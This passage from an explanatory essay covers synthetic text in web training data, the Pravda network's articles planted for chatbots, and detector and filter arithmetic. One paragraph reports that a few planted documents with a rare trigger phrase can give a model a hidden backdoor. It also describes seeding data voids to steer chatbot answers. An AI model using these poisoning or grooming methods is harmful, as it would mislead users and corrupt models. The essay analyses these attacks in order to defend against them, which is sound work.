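More data shrinks the sampling error but not the second term, so the total error has a floor. If *b* equals *s*, the floor matches the sampling error at a million examples when *p* is 0.1%, but at only 17 examples when *p* is 24%. If the generated text is better and *b* is only a tenth of *s*, the 17 rises to about 1,700. The proof correctly shows that progress stops, but how soon it stops depends on how much generated text differs from human text, which can't be derived from theory.

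*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) tested the error floor on small language models, using synthetic text generated by a small public model. Mixing synthetic and real text throughout training left a lasting error, and the effect was worse in models with more capacity. Training on the synthetic text first and the real text afterwards reduced the problem. When the synthetic text was good, models that started on it outperformed models trained on the same amount of real text alone.

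A company can train on the web's generated text first only if it knows which pages are generated. The experimenters knew which text was generated because they had produced it themselves.

The survey also notes a complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures. Some mean a model that produces rubbish, as in the jackrabbit example, and others mean one that improves more slowly than it would have on human text. Slower improvement is the more plausible worry for the web as it stands.

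### Generated text as a deliberate ingredient

Model developers now deliberately add generated text to training data, usually by having a language model rewrite human pages, for instance as clear explanations or as questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare such text with ordinary web text. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. When the data budget was large, however, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same error as web text alone with five to ten times less training. Textbooks generated without a human source did worse, and models trained only on them had notably higher error in many subjects.

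*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best proportion of rewritten text grows with the scale of training and differs between mathematics, code, question answering and general web text. In one test, a three-billion-parameter model trained on only five billion tokens of natural text, plus rewrites of that text, outperformed the model that had written the rewrites.

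Kang and colleagues' best mixture is close to the web's present composition, with about 24% generated pages, but the web is not necessarily well mixed for training. The developers chose good source pages, rewrote each in a controlled way and kept the originals. News DayFR also rewrote existing pages, in its case French newspaper articles, but dozens of other farms may paraphrase the same popular story while nobody paraphrases a dull but informative one. Other farms invent their articles from a prompt, which is closer to the generated textbooks that did badly. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that careless mixing may cause collapse, while careful selection can produce a gain instead.

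*No Model Required* (2026) filtered training text without a detector. It measured how far each stretch of text repeated something earlier and gave low scores to text with long matches. After six rounds of training on model output, the model trained on filtered text produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than the one trained on unfiltered text, with a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition within documents. A filter based on the model's own probabilities gave no significant gain in variety.

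These figures measure variety, and a false story about a town council can be as varied as a true one. This filter would therefore protect a model's style better than its factual accuracy.

### Stories planted for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages, mostly by machine translation. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to a web company in Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few visitors and were awkward to use, the project suggested that they were meant for the software that collects text for language models.

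The EU has banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since March 2022, and republishing their stories under other names gets around the ban. The operators didn't need to relocate because they were already outside the EU's reach.

In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of ten chatbots. It asked each one about 15 false claims that the network had spread, putting each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as somebody trying to produce propaganda. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 (12%) linked to one of the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected the chatbots.

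Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues replied that August in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They attributed the failures to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that a search returns poor ones.

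The two tests found similar rates of chatbots citing the network, 12% and 8%, but different rates of chatbots repeating its claims. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and a third of its questions invited the chatbot to help with propaganda, so its rate of repeated claims better reflects what a determined or misled user would encounter than what an ordinary user would. The academics also tested fewer chatbots, and a later version of the same chatbot can behave differently.

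Data voids probably explain most of the repetition. But this explanation overlaps with the volume of published claims, because somebody who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on subjects that nobody else covers. Researchers could separate the two by testing chatbots on claims that the network repeats thousands of times and that reliable newspapers have also examined. If chatbots repeat those claims too, volume matters. If they repeat only the claims that newspapers ignored, the remedy is more reporting, or a chatbot that tells users when it has found no good source.

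### Live search is a different route

A chatbot can get a false story from its training data or from a web search it runs while answering. When an answer links to an article, the chatbot has very probably searched. NewsGuard's 56 links are therefore evidence about search, and provide little evidence about what the models learned in training. The remaining answers could have come from either source.

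NewsGuard's yearly comparison also points to web search. In August 2024, the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of responses and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, when more of them were searching the web, they repeated false claims in 35% of responses and never declined. The 2024 rate was 26% among questions the chatbots answered (18 out of 69), so roughly half of the rise came from answering every question and the rest from answering less accurately.

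Search and training need different remedies. A search company can drop a content farm from its index today, and its answers will change as soon as the index updates. A claim learned in training can stay until the company trains the model again. Blocking the Pravda network in search would protect most people who ask about it now, but it wouldn't remove the network's articles from training data. A rule for training data also wouldn't stop a chatbot from finding those articles on the open web.

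The network's content can also enter training data through more reputable sites. In 2025 the Finnish company CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of an American think tank, counted nearly 2,000 links to the network in Wikipedia articles across 44 languages. A developer who blocked all the network's domains would still collect those articles, along with any false claims that editors had taken from the network.

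In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small number of planted documents could give a model a hidden fault, and that this number stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. Developers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. A low overall share of bad text is therefore less reassuring.

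The researchers trained the models to give an odd response to a phrase that appears almost nowhere else, so no other text contradicted the planted examples. This more closely resembles a data void, a topic on which nearly all the available pages are planted. The experiment doesn't show that a few false articles can change a model's answers about the news. Articles falsely reporting a well-known politician's death, for example, would be far outnumbered by pages that describe him as alive.

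### The arithmetic of a detector

A detector is the obvious way to remove generated pages. Let *p* be the generated share before filtering, *m* the share of generated pages that the detector misses and *e* the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The generated share of what remains is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)).

When 24% of pages are generated, and a filter misses 30% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the human ones, it keeps 7.2 generated pages and 75.24 human ones out of every 100. Generated pages then make up 8.7% of the remainder. If newer models push the miss rate to 90%, the generated share is 22.3%, barely below the 24% before filtering.

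False alarms remove the same number of human-written pages in both cases. An average crawl contains about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to judge. If 76% of them are human-written, filtering with a 1% false-alarm rate discards about 12 million human-written pages.

A detector's real error rate can be much higher than the rate its developer sets. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set its main detector for 1% false alarms on test collections, but the detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that combined English with another language. Bilingual pages make up a quarter of the web pages studied, and people wrote about 80% of them. If the error rate still holds, filtering with this detector would discard about 90 million bilingual pages written by people. The false alarms also clustered by site, perhaps because something in a site's template triggered them, so some publishers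 would lose nearly all their pages.

A developer who sets a detector to flag fewer human pages by mistake will miss more generated ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate of the detector Binoculars from 5% to 1% raised its miss rate from 20% to 27% on one standard test, according to He and Govindan. Applied to a crawl, the 5% setting would remove about 27 million more generated pages than the 1% setting, but also 48 million more human ones. The 5% setting is worth using only if removing a generated page does nearly twice as much good as losing a human page does harm.

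The commercial version of Pangram makes far fewer mistakes, flagging only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. But at He and Govindan's estimated price, scanning one crawl would cost over $100 million, so a large AI company would more likely build its own detector. Speed is a smaller problem, since the open version processed about 30 pages a second. A hundred machines working at that rate would finish a crawl in about six days.

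### Filters that don't read the text

Other filters use facts about a page instead of its wording. The table compares them with the detector, starting from a crawl in which 24% of pages are generated. The site-list row assumes, for illustration, that the crawl includes 15,000 farms with 1,000 generated pages each.

| Pages removed | Generated share of what remains | Human-written pages lost |
|---|---|---|
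| None | 24% | None |
| Those a detector flags, with 30% missed and 1% false alarms | 8.7% | 1% |
| Those a detector flags, with 90% missed and 1% false alarms | 22.3% | 1% |
| Those from 15,000 listed farms | 23.3% | Very few |
| Those outside the four best-linked tiers of domains | About 18% | About two-thirds |
| Those with no English | About 28% | About 40% |
| Those captured since the start of 2022 | Close to zero | Everything captured since then |

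A domain list makes few mistakes about the sites on it but misses most generated pages, because they are on ordinary business sites and unlisted farms. Old domains also cause errors. A developer who keeps only sites with a good reputation might admit CGS.org because it once belonged to a non-profit, while one who blocks *Silicon Canals* because of Brown Brothers Media also loses years of Dutch technology reporting.

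The better approach is to list a site only for certain dates. Common Crawl records when it captured each page, so a developer could keep the old reporting and drop what came after the site was sold. But the buyer may not announce the purchase, and the registration record may not show it. A sudden change in the site's style or rate of publication would be a useful clue that it has been sold.

Selecting pages by date alone is the most reliable way to get human text. The archive's capture date is better than the date printed on a page, which the owner can invent. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2019 can't contain an article from a 2025 chatbot. But a training set made only of old captures contains nothing about later events, laws or discoveries, so old captures are better used as a permanent part of the mixture, much like the original stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept in every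 generation.

**Link centrality** could be used as a filter because the best-linked domains have the least generated text, but the two lowest of the study's six tiers hold about 70% of pages, most of them human-written. Dropping both tiers would lower the generated share by only about six points and remove two-thirds of the human text, including the rabbit breeder and most other small sites. Operators can also buy links, as the 32 sites built around the SAPE network showed, and a filter that favored well-linked sites would give them another reason to do so.

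The best filter may also depend on the model's size. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* compared 23 versions of a training corpus using more than 2,000 models with 100 million to eight billion parameters. The ranking of the versions changed with scale and available resources. A large model needs so much text that a strict filter can force it to train on the same pages repeatedly. The ReScraper team trained models on up to 55.9 billion tokens, more than seven times the number left after its cleaning.

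Filtering training data by country follows from the idea of regulatory arbitrage, but it is the hardest filter to justify. Server addresses often give the wrong country because so many sites use foreign hosts. Filtering by national domain endings would remove local businesses and miss content farms on .com. A filter that excluded countries where publishers may leave machine-written text unlabelled would exclude the United States first, and no developer of an English-language model would accept that.

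The burden of filtering out pages by country domain would fall on honest publishers in poorer countries. For a hypothetical language with 200,000 pages online, half of them on an excluded country's domain, the filter would remove half of the pages a model could learn from. Losing the same 100,000 pages in English would remove less than 0.02% of the English-only pages in an average crawl. The share of generated text is also lower outside English, so dropping non-English pages would raise that share in the remaining data.

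Setting a separate threshold for each language would be fairer than a rule based on country. *ÜberWeb* (2026) reports that selecting text language by language reduced interference between languages in multilingual models. The resulting 20-trillion-token corpus was part of the training data for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. A developer would still need a good detector for each language, and the open version of Pangram performs much worse outside English.
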